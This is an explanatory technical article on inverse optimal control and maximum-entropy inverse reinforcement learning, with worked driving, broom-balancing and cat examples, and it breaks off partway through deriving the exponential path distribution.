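# Inferring objectives from demonstrations: inverse optimal control and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

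## Trajectories, objectives and the inverse problem

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring the objective a person, animal or machine is pursuing from its behaviour. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer specifies the objective as a cost, such as fuel burned or distance from a target, and a computer finds the behaviour that minimises it. Machine-learning researchers call the inverse problem inverse reinforcement learning. Roboticists use it to teach machines by example, and other researchers have used it to predict which way drivers will go. The same mathematics also lets robots revise their objective when a person pushes or redirects them.

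### A drive home as a decision problem

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models drives across a city, such as a driver's trip home, and supplies most of the vocabulary. The *state* is the road segment the car is on. An *action* is the driver's choice to turn left, turn right or go straight on at the next intersection. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. Roads are a convenient example because the map shows exactly where each turn leads. Where the same action can have several outcomes, as on ice, the dynamics give a probability for each possible next state.

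*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as a minimal set of variables which, together with future inputs, determines the system's future regardless of its past. Which variables are needed depends on the problem. The car's current road segment is enough for choosing a route, but steering round a parked van requires its position, heading and speed. For a racing car, the state may also need to include the condition of the tyres and suspension.

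A *trajectory*, or path, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task or plan to its end, here from the office car park to the front door. The *horizon* is the number of time steps a plan covers. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including streets where this driver has never been. A policy, a starting point and the dynamics produce a trajectory. If the policy or the dynamics are random, the trajectory can differ from day to day.

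The driver's objective is represented as either a *reward*, which the agent maximises, or a *cost*, which the agent minimises. The cost is the reward with its sign reversed. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The definition usually also includes a discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total finite when a task has no natural end.

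### The linear objective

Ziebart and colleagues supposed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other things. A map does not list stress. It does list *features*, measurable properties of each step such as the length of the segment, its speed limit and the kind of turn that leads out of it. The total of one feature along a trajectory is its *feature count*: so many miles of motorway, so many left turns. The standard assumption is that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of these counts:

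reward(τ) = θ · f(τ), where f(τ) = φ(s₀, a₀) + φ(s₁, a₁) + … + φ(s_T, a_T)

Here τ is the trajectory, φ(s, a) is the list of features for one state and action, f(τ) is the list of feature counts, and T is the last step. The list θ has one weight for each feature. The dot product multiplies each count by its weight and adds the results.

A weight is negative for something the driver avoids and positive for something the driver seeks. The ratio of two weights gives the rate at which the driver will trade one for the other. If a minute of driving has weight −2 and a left turn has weight −1, the driver will accept up to two extra left turns to save a minute. Only the ratios matter for choosing the best route, because doubling every weight doubles every total and leaves the ranking of routes unchanged.

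When chance plays a part, a policy can produce trajectories with different feature counts. The policy's *feature expectation* is the average feature count over these trajectories, and its expected reward is θ multiplied by that average, as with a single trajectory.

This simple formula assumes that the fifth left turn adds exactly as much to the total cost as the first, and that the list of features contains everything the driver cares about. No choice of weights on distance and turns will explain a driver who avoids one street because of its potholes. In exchange, the designer no longer has to set the weights by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example of a task where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off different considerations. They assumed that the features were known and that the reward was a linear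 combination of them, and used an expert's demonstrations in place of hand-set weights. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that an expert provides as an example of how to do the task.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

In the forward problem, θ is the input and behaviour is the output. Suppose the driver has two ways home and cares about only two features, minutes and left turns. We measure both in minutes, so a left turn is as bad as c extra minutes.

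| Route | Minutes | Left turns | Total cost if c = 0.25 | Total cost if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 12 | 1 | 12.25 | 13 |
| Back streets | 10 | 5 | 11.25 | 15 |

A driver should take the back streets if a left turn counts as 15 seconds, but the main road if it counts as a full minute. A real city has far too many routes to list in a table, so planners use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the destination, or reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. Both are methods for finding the best behaviour under a given objective.

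The inverse problem is to infer c from the driver's choices. Suppose the driver takes the main road. If the driver considers that the better route, then 12 + c is no more than 10 + 5c, so c is at least 0.5. On another trip the driver accepts three left turns to save four minutes, so 3c is no more than 4. Together, the two choices put the driver's cost of a left turn between 30 and 80 seconds.

The inference depended on the route the driver passed up, so the observer had to know the road network as well as the driver's behaviour. In Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the problem, which Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) reproduce in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, the observer is given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment that includes the agent's own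 body. In the terms used above, the observer has the whole Markov decision process except the reward function, which must be inferred.

Most algorithms for the inverse problem, as Osa and colleagues describe them, contain a solver for the forward problem. They start with initial weights, compute the behaviour those weights would produce, compare it with the demonstrations, adjust the weights and repeat. This takes a lot of computation because each round may require planning the whole task again.

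### Two names for one problem

The double name comes from two research communities. Control theorists usually describe a system by equations for continuous quantities such as position and velocity. They speak of control inputs where computer scientists speak of actions, and they minimise costs. Their inverse problem goes back to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimality, in which he started from a control law and asked what cost would make it optimal. Reinforcement learning developed around Markov decision processes and maximising rewards, so when Russell posed the question in that field, it became *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

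Inverse optimal control (IOC) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) once differed in more than name. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that early work on IOC in control theory aimed at stability more than optimality. Instead of demonstrations, it often used a control-Lyapunov function, which is used to prove that a controller brings a system to rest at the intended state. Adams and colleagues date the merger to 2012, when a group of control researchers replaced the known control law with observed trajectories, and they regard the two names as interchangeable from then on. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had already treated them as synonyms in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), where they used the name IOC for a method they had published as IRL a year before. Economists call the problem structural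 estimation of Markov decision processes.

### How far ahead a plan reaches

A horizon can span a whole task or only its next few moments. A navigation app plans from the car's present position to the front door, so its horizon is the entire drive. The controller that steers a self-driving car may plan just a few seconds ahead, using *model predictive control* (MPC). As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the controller measures the present state and computes the sequence of N inputs with the lowest cost over the next N steps. It applies the first input, discards the rest, and then repeats the process from the new state. With steps of a tenth of a second and N = 30, the controller of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour plans about 40 metres ahead and replans about every 1.3 metres.

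A controller that plans only a short way ahead may act too late. For example, a fast car heading for an obstacle may not brake in time, because the obstacle comes within the planning horizon only when there is no longer room to stop. Engineers guard against this by restricting the states in which a plan may end and by adding a terminal cost, a term that depends on the plan's final state and stands in for everything after it. Gammelli and colleagues report that a carefully designed controller of this kind can come very close to one with an unlimited horizon. They add that nearly all practical optimal control systems replan in a similar way, including those that start from a trajectory computed in advance.

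Both the app and the steering controller produce a *full-horizon trajectory*, which covers every step of the horizon. For the app, that is the whole drive home, and for the controller it is three seconds of driving. A method that compares full-horizon trajectories may be comparing whole tasks or only very short parts of them. The forty metres driven in three seconds will seldom include more than one left turn, so they show little about how a driver weighs left turns against travel time, but they can show a good deal about how close to parked cars the driver will pass.

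### Why learn the objective at all

A learner could instead copy the driver's actions without inferring the driver's objective. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy directly on recorded pairs of states and actions, much as one trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. It needs no reward and, in its usual form, no model of the dynamics.

Copying an expert's actions can fail in situations the recorded drives don't cover. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a driver trained by copying learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at intersections the expert never visited. A learner that has picked up the expert's preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a sensible route through those streets too. Copying also leads to drift, because a small error takes the car into a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next error is likely to be larger.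 Engineers can reduce the drift by asking the expert what to do in the states the learner actually reaches, but this takes more of the expert's time.

Learning an objective also lets us combine evidence from different tasks. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that a driver's weights stay the same whatever the destination, so they could learn one θ from trips all over a city. We can then use the same θ to plan a route to an address that appears in none of the recordings.

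Osa and colleagues suggest choosing between learning a policy and learning a reward by asking which is the more compact description. For a four-legged robot crossing rough ground, they favor learning the reward, because a cost that depends on features of the terrain carries over to new ground, while a list of where an expert placed the robot's feet does not. For surgical knot-tying, they favor copying the expert, because it is hard to say which features of the scene matter and a learner can predict good trajectories directly from the recorded ones.

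Ng and Russell made a stronger claim for the reward, calling it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Transferability is the most important of these properties because the driver's preferences still hold if a bridge closes or the driver switches to a lorry, and a planner can use them to work out new behaviour when the old policy may be wrong. Control researchers make the same case. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) presents the recovered cost as a basis for computing policies for similar tasks.

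Experiments give mixed support for estimating a reward instead of imitating behavior directly. Adams and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared policies computed from an estimated reward with policies learned by direct imitation. The policies based on an estimated reward performed clearly better when the reward was simple or the dynamics changed after training, but estimating the reward only added error when it was complicated and the dynamics stayed fixed. In 2017 the same researchers found that estimating the reward could also work better for complicated rewards, given a good representation of the reward and the dynamics. Direct mappings from sensory input to action also remain prominent in robotics, including vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions into movement. The case for recovering an objective is strongest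 when the learner will face situations, or have a body, that the demonstrations did not cover.

Recovering the objective is hard for two reasons. First, many objectives fit the same behaviour. A θ of all zeros even makes every possible drive optimal. Second, people do not act optimally, so a method that assumes each choice is the best one available will misinterpret their behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues addressed this using the principle of maximum entropy, assigning every route some probability and better routes a higher one.

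## Recovering a cost function from optimal behaviour

In 1964, Kalman asked which costs, if any, a given controller minimises. Bellman and Kalaba (1963) had already asked much the same question in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* and found methods for some simple cases. Kalman found a complete test for linear systems with a single control input.

### Kalman's test

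Without some limits, the question is trivial. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, point out that a suitable choice of cost makes any controller optimal, even one that makes the system unstable. Kalman therefore considered only linear dynamics that stay the same over time. He assumed that the controller measures the whole state x, responds to every kind of change in it, and sets the control to u = −Kx, where K is a fixed list of gains. He also required the cost to be quadratic, meaning that it adds up squares and products of the state variables, plus the square of the control. An error of two metres then adds four times as much to the cost as an error of one metre.

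Kalman's test uses a quantity that engineers call the *return difference*. Imagine cutting the feedback loop where the controller's output enters the system, and feeding in a sine wave of size 1. The wave passes through the system and the controller and comes back to the cut with a different size and timing. The return difference is the wave that went in minus the wave that came back. For dynamics dx/dt = Ax + Bu, it is

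return difference at frequency ω = 1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B

where i is the square root of −1 and I is the identity matrix. The result is a complex number, and its absolute value is the size of the difference.

Kalman proved that a stable controller of this kind minimises some quadratic cost if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. Feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by the return difference, so a value of 2 halves the effect and a value of 0.5 doubles it. As Obermayer and Muckler word the theorem, a control law is optimal exactly when adding feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components.

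### A worked example with one variable

Suppose a controller should hold a quantity x at zero, but x drifts away when left alone, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a hand. The dynamics are dx/dt = x + u, where u is the control input, so without control x moves away faster the further it is from zero. If the controller applies u = −kx, the dynamics become dx/dt = (1 − k)x, and any gain k above 1 brings x back to zero.

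The cost is the integral over time of q x² + r u². The weight q is the price of deviation, and r, which must be positive, is the price of control effort. Write p x² for the lowest cost achievable from x onwards. Under the best control, the cost paid at each instant equals the fall in p x², and under any other control it is greater. In symbols,

minimum over u of [q x² + r u² + 2px(x + u)] = 0

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −(p/r)x, so k = p/r. Substituting this back gives q + 2p − p²/r = 0, which is the Riccati equation for this system. Replacing p with rk and rearranging gives

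q/r = k² − 2k

An observer who knows k can therefore calculate q/r. A gain of 3 gives q/r = 3, so the controller minimises 3x² + u². A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the system but gives q/r = −0.75. It would be optimal only if deviation from zero reduced the cost, so no non-negative cost explains it.

Kalman's test leads to the same conclusions. The return difference here is 1 + k/(iω − 1), and its squared absolute value is (ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1). For a stabilising controller, this is at least 1 at every frequency if and only if k is at least 2. With k = 3, the absolute value of the return difference is 2 at zero frequency and falls towards 1 as the frequency rises. With k = 1.5, it is 0.5 at zero frequency.

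A gentle controller can fail to be optimal for any cost, even one that penalizes effort heavily. We can check this by adding up the deviation and the effort separately, starting from x = 1.

| Gain k | Total squared deviation | Total squared control | q/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

The controller with k = 1.5 does worse than the one with k = 2 in both columns. It pushes so weakly that x returns to zero slowly, so it has to push for longer. A gain of 2 brings x back to zero with the least effort, so someone who had to bring x back but otherwise cared only about effort would choose it.

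As with the driver's weights, the calculation recovers only the ratio q/r and not the overall scale.

Obermayer and Muckler applied this method to human operators who were trying to keep a displayed error near zero. Other researchers had already fitted equations to the operators, and Obermayer and Muckler computed the cost that each fitted controller would minimise. With r fixed at 1, some of the other weights came out negative. In one set of eight conditions, one of the three weights was negative every time, which, taken literally, means that the operators wanted some of their errors to grow.

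Obermayer and Muckler suggested other explanations. An operator who minimises the absolute error can look non-optimal if the method only allows squared terms in the cost. The fitted equations may also have left out quantities that the operators responded to. When Obermayer and Muckler added one such quantity to one of the models and gave it a moderate weight, they obtained a valid cost. They had few data, generally from one person per condition, so the negative weights are weak evidence about how people control things. But the results do show that a controller can fail Kalman's test because the observer has modelled it badly.

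### Different costs with the same controller

In the broom example, the controller determined the cost except for its scale. But most systems have more state variables than controls, and then many different costs can lead to the same controller.

Consider a cart on a frictionless track with position y, velocity v and a control u that sets its acceleration. The controller u = −(y + √3 v) brings it to rest at y = 0 and minimises the integral of y² + v² + u². Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, reviews an earlier study by Suga, who found that the same controller also minimises the integral of

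y² + a·yv + v² + u²

for any number a. The extra term makes no difference because yv is the rate of change of y²/2. Its total over the whole journey is therefore −y²/2 at the starting position, whichever controller brings the cart to rest at zero. A positive a adds a charge while the cart moves away from the target and gives a refund while it moves back, and the two always add up to the same amount.

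Yokoyama objected that Suga's costs were often unrealistic because they could become negative. Requiring every state's cost to be non-negative limits a to between −2 and 2, but this still leaves infinitely many costs. Reinforcement learning researchers later studied the equivalent change to a reward and called it potential shaping.

Casti (1974), in *A Note on the General Inverse Problem of Optimal Control Theory*, derived equations for all the costs for which a given controller is optimal, including controllers of nonlinear systems. For linear systems with quadratic costs and a fixed penalty on control, Casti found a unique cost only when there are as many independent controls as state variables. With fewer controls, the gains determine only part of the value function, which gives the lowest achievable cost from each state, and each choice of the remaining part leads to a different cost.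 The value function must still be positive, and Casti credits Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler (1973) with the exact conditions on the gains and the control matrix B under which a positive one exists. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for any two integral costs to produce the same feedback law under the same dynamics.

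### From a controller to a recorded trajectory

Kalman's problem starts from a control law that gives a control for every state, but a recording of a person walking across a room contains only the states the person passed through. To infer a cost from the recording, we can use the fact that no small change to an optimal sequence of controls reduces the total cost.

Suppose we know the dynamics and the starting state. The controls U = (u₀, u₁, …) then determine the whole trajectory and its feature counts f₁(U), f₂(U) and so on. Control researchers attach the weights θ to costs, so here a positive weight marks something the expert avoids. If the recorded controls are optimal and nothing restricts them, the gradient of the total cost with respect to the controls is zero:

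θ₁∇f₁(U) + θ₂∇f₂(U) + … = 0

We can compute every gradient from the recording, which leaves only the weights unknown. The weights enter linearly, so we have a system of linear equations, one for each control.

For example, suppose x starts at 5 and each control is simply added to it. The expert applies −3 and then −1, so x becomes 2 and then 1. The cost is q times the sum of the squared positions plus r times the sum of the squared controls. Changing the first control shifts both later positions, while changing the second shifts only the last one. After dividing by 2, the two equations are

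q(2 + 1) − 3r = 0

q(1) − 1r = 0

Both give q = r. The equation for the first control includes the final position because an early action affects everything that follows, so this simple form of the method needs a recording that continues to the end of the task. Later methods can use incomplete recordings.

Real recordings rarely fit this exactly. Suppose the second push is −1.2, which leaves x at 0.8. The equations become 2.8q − 3r = 0 and 0.8q − 1.2r = 0. The first gives q/r = 1.07 and the second gives 1.5, so only q = r = 0 satisfies both. The usual remedy is to set one weight to 1 and choose the others by least squares, minimising the sum of the squared left-hand sides. Setting r to 1 gives q/r = 1.10, while setting q to 1 gives 1.12, so with imperfect data the answer depends slightly on which weight we fix.

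Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl (2012), in *A Convex Approach to Inverse Optimal Control*, used this method to study how people walk. They modelled a walker as a unicycle, with forward speed and turning rate as the two controls, and estimated c, the weight of forward effort relative to turning effort. They first simulated paths with c = 3.7 and added random errors to the recorded states. The method recovered the right value, though larger errors required longer recordings. The calculation took 0.032 seconds. This was a fairly easy test, because they averaged 60 noisy copies of each path before applying the method, which cuts random error almost eightfold.

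Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues then used motion-capture recordings of people crossing a gymnasium to reach a porch whose position and orientation varied. The predicted path did not match the observed one perfectly, which they attributed to the simplicity of the unicycle model. The predicted path also missed the porch at first because their equations did not require it to end there, and they corrected this with a further search. Combining several recordings gave better predictions than using one.

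Limits on the state or the controls can make the gradient of the cost nonzero at the optimum. For example, a driver whose van has a speed limiter may want to go faster than the recorded speed. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the zero-gradient rule to problems with constraints by adding a *multiplier* for each limit. The multiplier measures how strongly the limit holds the solution back, and it is zero wherever the limit has no effect. The multipliers are unknown, like the weights, but both enter the conditions linearly for a recorded trajectory. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) formulates estimating them together as a regression problem.

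Roboticists call this method inverse KKT. *Learning to Sequence and Blend Robot Skills via Differentiable Optimization* (2022) credits Englert and colleagues with using it to find cost parameters from demonstrations. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) uses the same KKT conditions to help find unknown constraints.

### Solving the control problem for each candidate

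Another approach is the loop of planning and comparison that most inverse algorithms use. Mombaur and colleagues used it, as a *two-level* method, to model human walking and then ran the resulting model on a humanoid robot. The inner level solves the ordinary control problem for one candidate θ. The outer level searches for the θ whose solution comes closest to the recording:

minimise over θ: ‖recorded trajectory − optimal trajectory for θ‖²

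We can apply this to the imperfect recording above, with pushes of −3 and −1.2, by comparing the controls.

| Candidate q/r | Best first push | Best second push | Squared mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.27 | −0.91 | 0.61 |
| 1 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −3.64 | −0.91 | 0.49 |

A ratio of 1 is the best of all possible values, not just these three. No ratio produces a second push of 1.2, because the optimal second push in this problem is never larger than 1. The two-level method treats the extra 0.2 as error, whereas the least-squares method changes its estimate of q/r to fit it.

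The two methods make different assumptions about why observed and predicted behaviour differ. Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues describe the standard approach as assuming that the expert's decisions are optimal and then trying to reduce this difference. They assumed instead that the recording is perfect and the expert is only approximately optimal, and they measured the expert's imperfection by how far the gradient is from zero.

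The gradient also depends only on how the cost changes for trajectories close to the expert's. If a walker passes a pillar on the left when going right would have been a little shorter, the gradient can still be zero, and we can still learn from the recording how the walker trades distance against closeness to the pillar. A two-level method may predict a path on the right for every reasonable θ and produce a large mismatch. However, a zero gradient does not prove that the trajectory is a minimum. The equations still hold if we reverse the sign of every weight, so we have to decide separately which quantities count as costs.

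The main drawback of the two-level method is the amount of computation it needs. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (2024) notes that two-level problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013) compared a continuous-time version of the gradient method with three methods that repeatedly solve the control problem, including that of Mombaur and colleagues. They simulated a linear system, a unicycle and a bending elastic rod. The gradient method was the fastest. It also recovered the true cost better than the others when the perturbations to the system were small, and about as well when they were large.

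Later work has been less favourable to the gradient method when the recordings are noisy. The recorded positions supply the coefficients of the equations, so noise in the positions puts errors in the coefficients. In the small example, the larger push changed both the control in the second equation, from 1 to 1.2, and the position, from 1 to 0.8. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem, and *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (2023) treats it as one.

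Ordinary least squares does not correct for such errors. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (2022) describes the approximate KKT methods as sensitive to noise and statistically inconsistent, so the estimate may settle on the wrong weights however many recordings we use. *3DIOC* (2024) uses KKT conditions for noise-free data and a two-level formulation for noisy data. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* reports that researchers now agree inverse KKT, in its current form, should not be used on human motion, which is always noisy.

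The gradient method is quick and accurate on clean data from a machine, but the slower two-level method is safer for recordings of people. Researchers are still developing the two-level method, and *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (2026) is a recent example.

### Ng and Russell's inequality

We can take gradients with respect to controls only if the controls are continuous. When the choice is discrete, such as whether to turn left or right at a junction, we have to compare the chosen action with each alternative. Ng and Russell did this for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and described the complete set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

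Suppose there is a finite number of states and the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let γ be the discount factor. Let P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes the expert's action, and let P_a be the same table for some other action a. The value V of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP*V. Solving for V gives

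V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R

The expert's policy is optimal if, in every state, its action leads on average to a state at least as valuable as any other action would. The reward of the present state drops out of the comparison because the agent receives it whatever it does next. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition P*V ≥ P_aV from the standard definition of an optimal policy. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's inequality:

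(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Everything except R is known, so this is a list of linear inequalities in the rewards. As with the driver, a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes the left-hand side zero. So does any reward that is equal in every state, because then no action can lead anywhere better. These solutions exist for every policy, so Ng and Russell's inequality on its own can never reject one. Kalman's test could reject a controller because he had fixed a positive penalty on control.

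A small example shows how little the inequality may determine. A cat is either indoors or outdoors, and each hour it either stays put or goes through the cat flap. It always comes in when it is outdoors and stays in when it is indoors. With γ = 0.9, the value of being indoors is 10 times the indoor reward, and the value of being outdoors is the outdoor reward plus 9 times the indoor reward. The inequality then requires only that the indoor reward be at least as large as the outdoor reward. Indoor and outdoor rewards of 1 and 0.99 satisfy it, as do 1 and −1.

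Among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell chose the one that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the others. In each state, they measured the gap between the expert's action and the best alternative by comparing the values of the states to which the actions lead. They then maximised the sum of these gaps, minus a penalty λ times the total size of the rewards, with an upper limit on the size of each reward. Without this limit, doubling every reward would double every gap. The sum, the penalty and the constraints can all be written with linear expressions, so the problem can be solved efficiently by linear programming.

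For the cat, the sum of the gaps is twice the difference between the two rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and λ is below 2, the linear programme gives +1 for indoors and −1 for outdoors. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gaps and both rewards become zero. The cat's behaviour showed only that it liked being indoors at least as much as outdoors. The limit on rewards and the penalty alone determined the strength of that preference. Ng and Russell called their selection rule a heuristic. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes such rules as secondary objectives and notes that studies have chosen different ones to suit their applications.

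Ng and Russell also considered the more realistic case where the observer has only recorded trajectories. Here, as The Gradient explains, they replaced the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features. Their algorithm looks for weights that make the expert's trajectories score higher than those of every other policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies being compared, and repeats. If the expert scores lower than one of the other policies, the shortfall counts double but does not rule the weights out.

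This tolerance matters because exact inequalities are sensitive to errors in the recorded policy. Suppose the observer wrongly records that the cat always goes through the flap, whether it is indoors or outdoors. Being outdoors must then be at least as valuable as being indoors, and vice versa. Only equal rewards satisfy both conditions, so one wrong entry in the policy removes all the information about what the cat prefers.

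Ratliff and colleagues' method, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, looks for weights under which the demonstration has a lower cost than every alternative trajectory, by a margin that grows as the alternative departs from the demonstration. To allow for imperfect experts, the method includes a slack variable that absorbs any failure to meet the margin, and it keeps the slack small. Abbeel and Ng instead looked for a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations, without requiring that the recovered reward be the expert's own.

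All these methods can return an answer when the expert is only roughly optimal, but they treat departures from the optimum as a quantity to minimise and do not give the probability that a person with particular preferences would make a particular mistake. This becomes a problem when someone's choices vary. Under Ng and Russell's inequality, a driver who takes the main road on nineteen mornings and the back streets on the twentieth must value the two routes exactly equally, just as if the driver had taken each route ten times.

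## The maximum-entropy distribution over paths

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that a learner can do as well as an expert without learning the expert's reward function, provided the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the learner's policy has the same feature expectations as the expert's, it earns the same expected reward whatever the weights are. Ziebart and colleagues kept this guarantee and added a rule for choosing among the many policies that match the expert's feature expectations. Their rule assigns a probability to every path, so it can model a driver who prefers the main road but takes the back streets one morning in twenty.

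### Matching the expert's feature expectations

Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations and μ_L for the learner's. The proof takes two lines:

learner's expected reward − expert's expected reward = θ · μ_L − θ · μ_E = θ · (μ_L − μ_E)

|θ · (μ_L − μ_E)| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ_L − μ_E‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. If the feature expectations match exactly, the right-hand side is zero for every θ. If they differ by at most ε and the length of θ is at most 1, the two rewards differ by at most ε.

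If a driver and a learner both average 11 minutes and two left turns per trip, the learner's trips are as good as the driver's on average, whether the driver hates left turns or enjoys them. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm computes weights, but it uses them only to find new policies.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible, and the learner reproduced all five. In the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human driver and 0.133 for the learner. Nobody had specified a true reward for any style, so the test could show only that the learner's behaviour looked right and its features roughly matched the driver's.

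The guarantee covers only the listed features. If part of the expert's reward depends on something else, such as potholes, the learner can fall short of the expert by an amount that grows with the size of that part. The learner also matches the expert's mistakes. If the driver dislikes turns but makes some by accident, the learner makes just as many on average.

Mistakes also make it harder to say which behaviour matches the demonstrations. Suppose three routes take equally long and differ only in having 0, 1 or 2 turns, and a driver averages 0.5 turns over many trips. No route has half a turn, so the learner has to match the average by choosing a route at random at the start of each trip. It could take the routes with 0 and 1 turns half the time each, or the route with 0 turns three-quarters of the time and the route with 2 turns one-quarter of the time. Infinitely many mixtures between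 these two also match the average.

All these mixtures earn the same reward under any θ, so feature matching gives no reason to prefer one. But their predictions differ: the driver never takes the route with two turns under the first mixture, and takes it on one trip in four under the second. Predicting the driver's next route therefore requires a further rule for choosing among the mixtures.

### Looking for a clear winner

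Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, avoided mixtures by looking for a reward that makes the demonstrated path the best. They regarded feature matching as demanding because it requires the learner to be nearly as good as the expert for every θ. They also wanted to learn from examples on several maps and plan on a new one.

In symbols, their margin requirement for each demonstration is

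θ · f(demonstration) + ζ ≥ maximum over paths τ of [θ · f(τ) + L(τ)]

The loss L(τ) measures how much τ differs from the demonstration, for example by counting the places on τ that the teacher did not visit. The demonstration's reward has to reach the right-hand side, and the slack ζ is any shortfall. The method minimises the squared length of θ plus a penalty on the slack.

To improve θ, the computer adds the loss to the current reward and plans the best path. It then shifts θ towards the demonstration's feature counts and away from those of the planned path. Any fast route planner can do the planning step, so the method works on large maps.

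Ratliff and colleagues gave the learner a satellite image and one example path. The learner then planned paths in another part of the image, along roads if the example had followed a road and through trees if the example had kept to the trees. On a second map, made from laser readings, they compared the method with a classifier that predicted the teacher's next step directly. The classifier typically predicted 70 to 85 per cent of steps correctly, but its paths matched the teacher's poorly.

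The method works poorly when no reward makes the demonstrations clearly best. In the three-route example, suppose the driver took the route with no turns on half the trips and the one-turn route on the other half. Let c be the cost of a turn, and let the loss be 1 for any route other than the one demonstrated.

A trip with no turns meets its target only if c is at least 1. A trip with one turn has to beat both the route with none and the route with two, which no value of c allows. For any c between 0 and 1, the no-turn trip misses its target by 1 − c and the one-turn trip by 1 + c. The total slack is therefore 2 whatever the value of c, and the penalty on the size of θ sets c to zero. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, gives the same answer.

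When c is zero, all three routes are equally good, although the driver never took the one with two turns. The method discards the evidence that the driver avoids turns because the driver did not avoid them consistently. Ziebart and colleagues argue that such cases arise often, either because people behave imperfectly or because the planner's model leaves out something that affected their choices.

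### Deriving the exponential formula

Ziebart and colleagues went back to feature matching and used entropy to choose among the mixtures. The entropy of a distribution over paths is

H = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ)

where the sum runs over all paths. It is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely. Edwin Jaynes, in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), proposed that among all the distributions consistent with what we know, we should choose the one with the highest entropy. Jaynes described this choice as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

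| Mixture with an average of 0.5 turns | 0 turns | 1 turn | 2 turns | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two turns | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Never one turn | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.90 |

The first two mixtures each give one route zero probability, which an average of 0.5 turns does not justify. The maximum-entropy mixture gives all three routes nonzero probability.

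To find this mixture in general, let f̃ be the average feature counts in the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise H subject to two constraints:

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1

The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number. Call the multipliers θ for the features, one for each, and η for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. The combined expression is

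−Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) + θ · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + η(Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, its derivative with respect to each path's probability is zero:

−ln P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + η = 0

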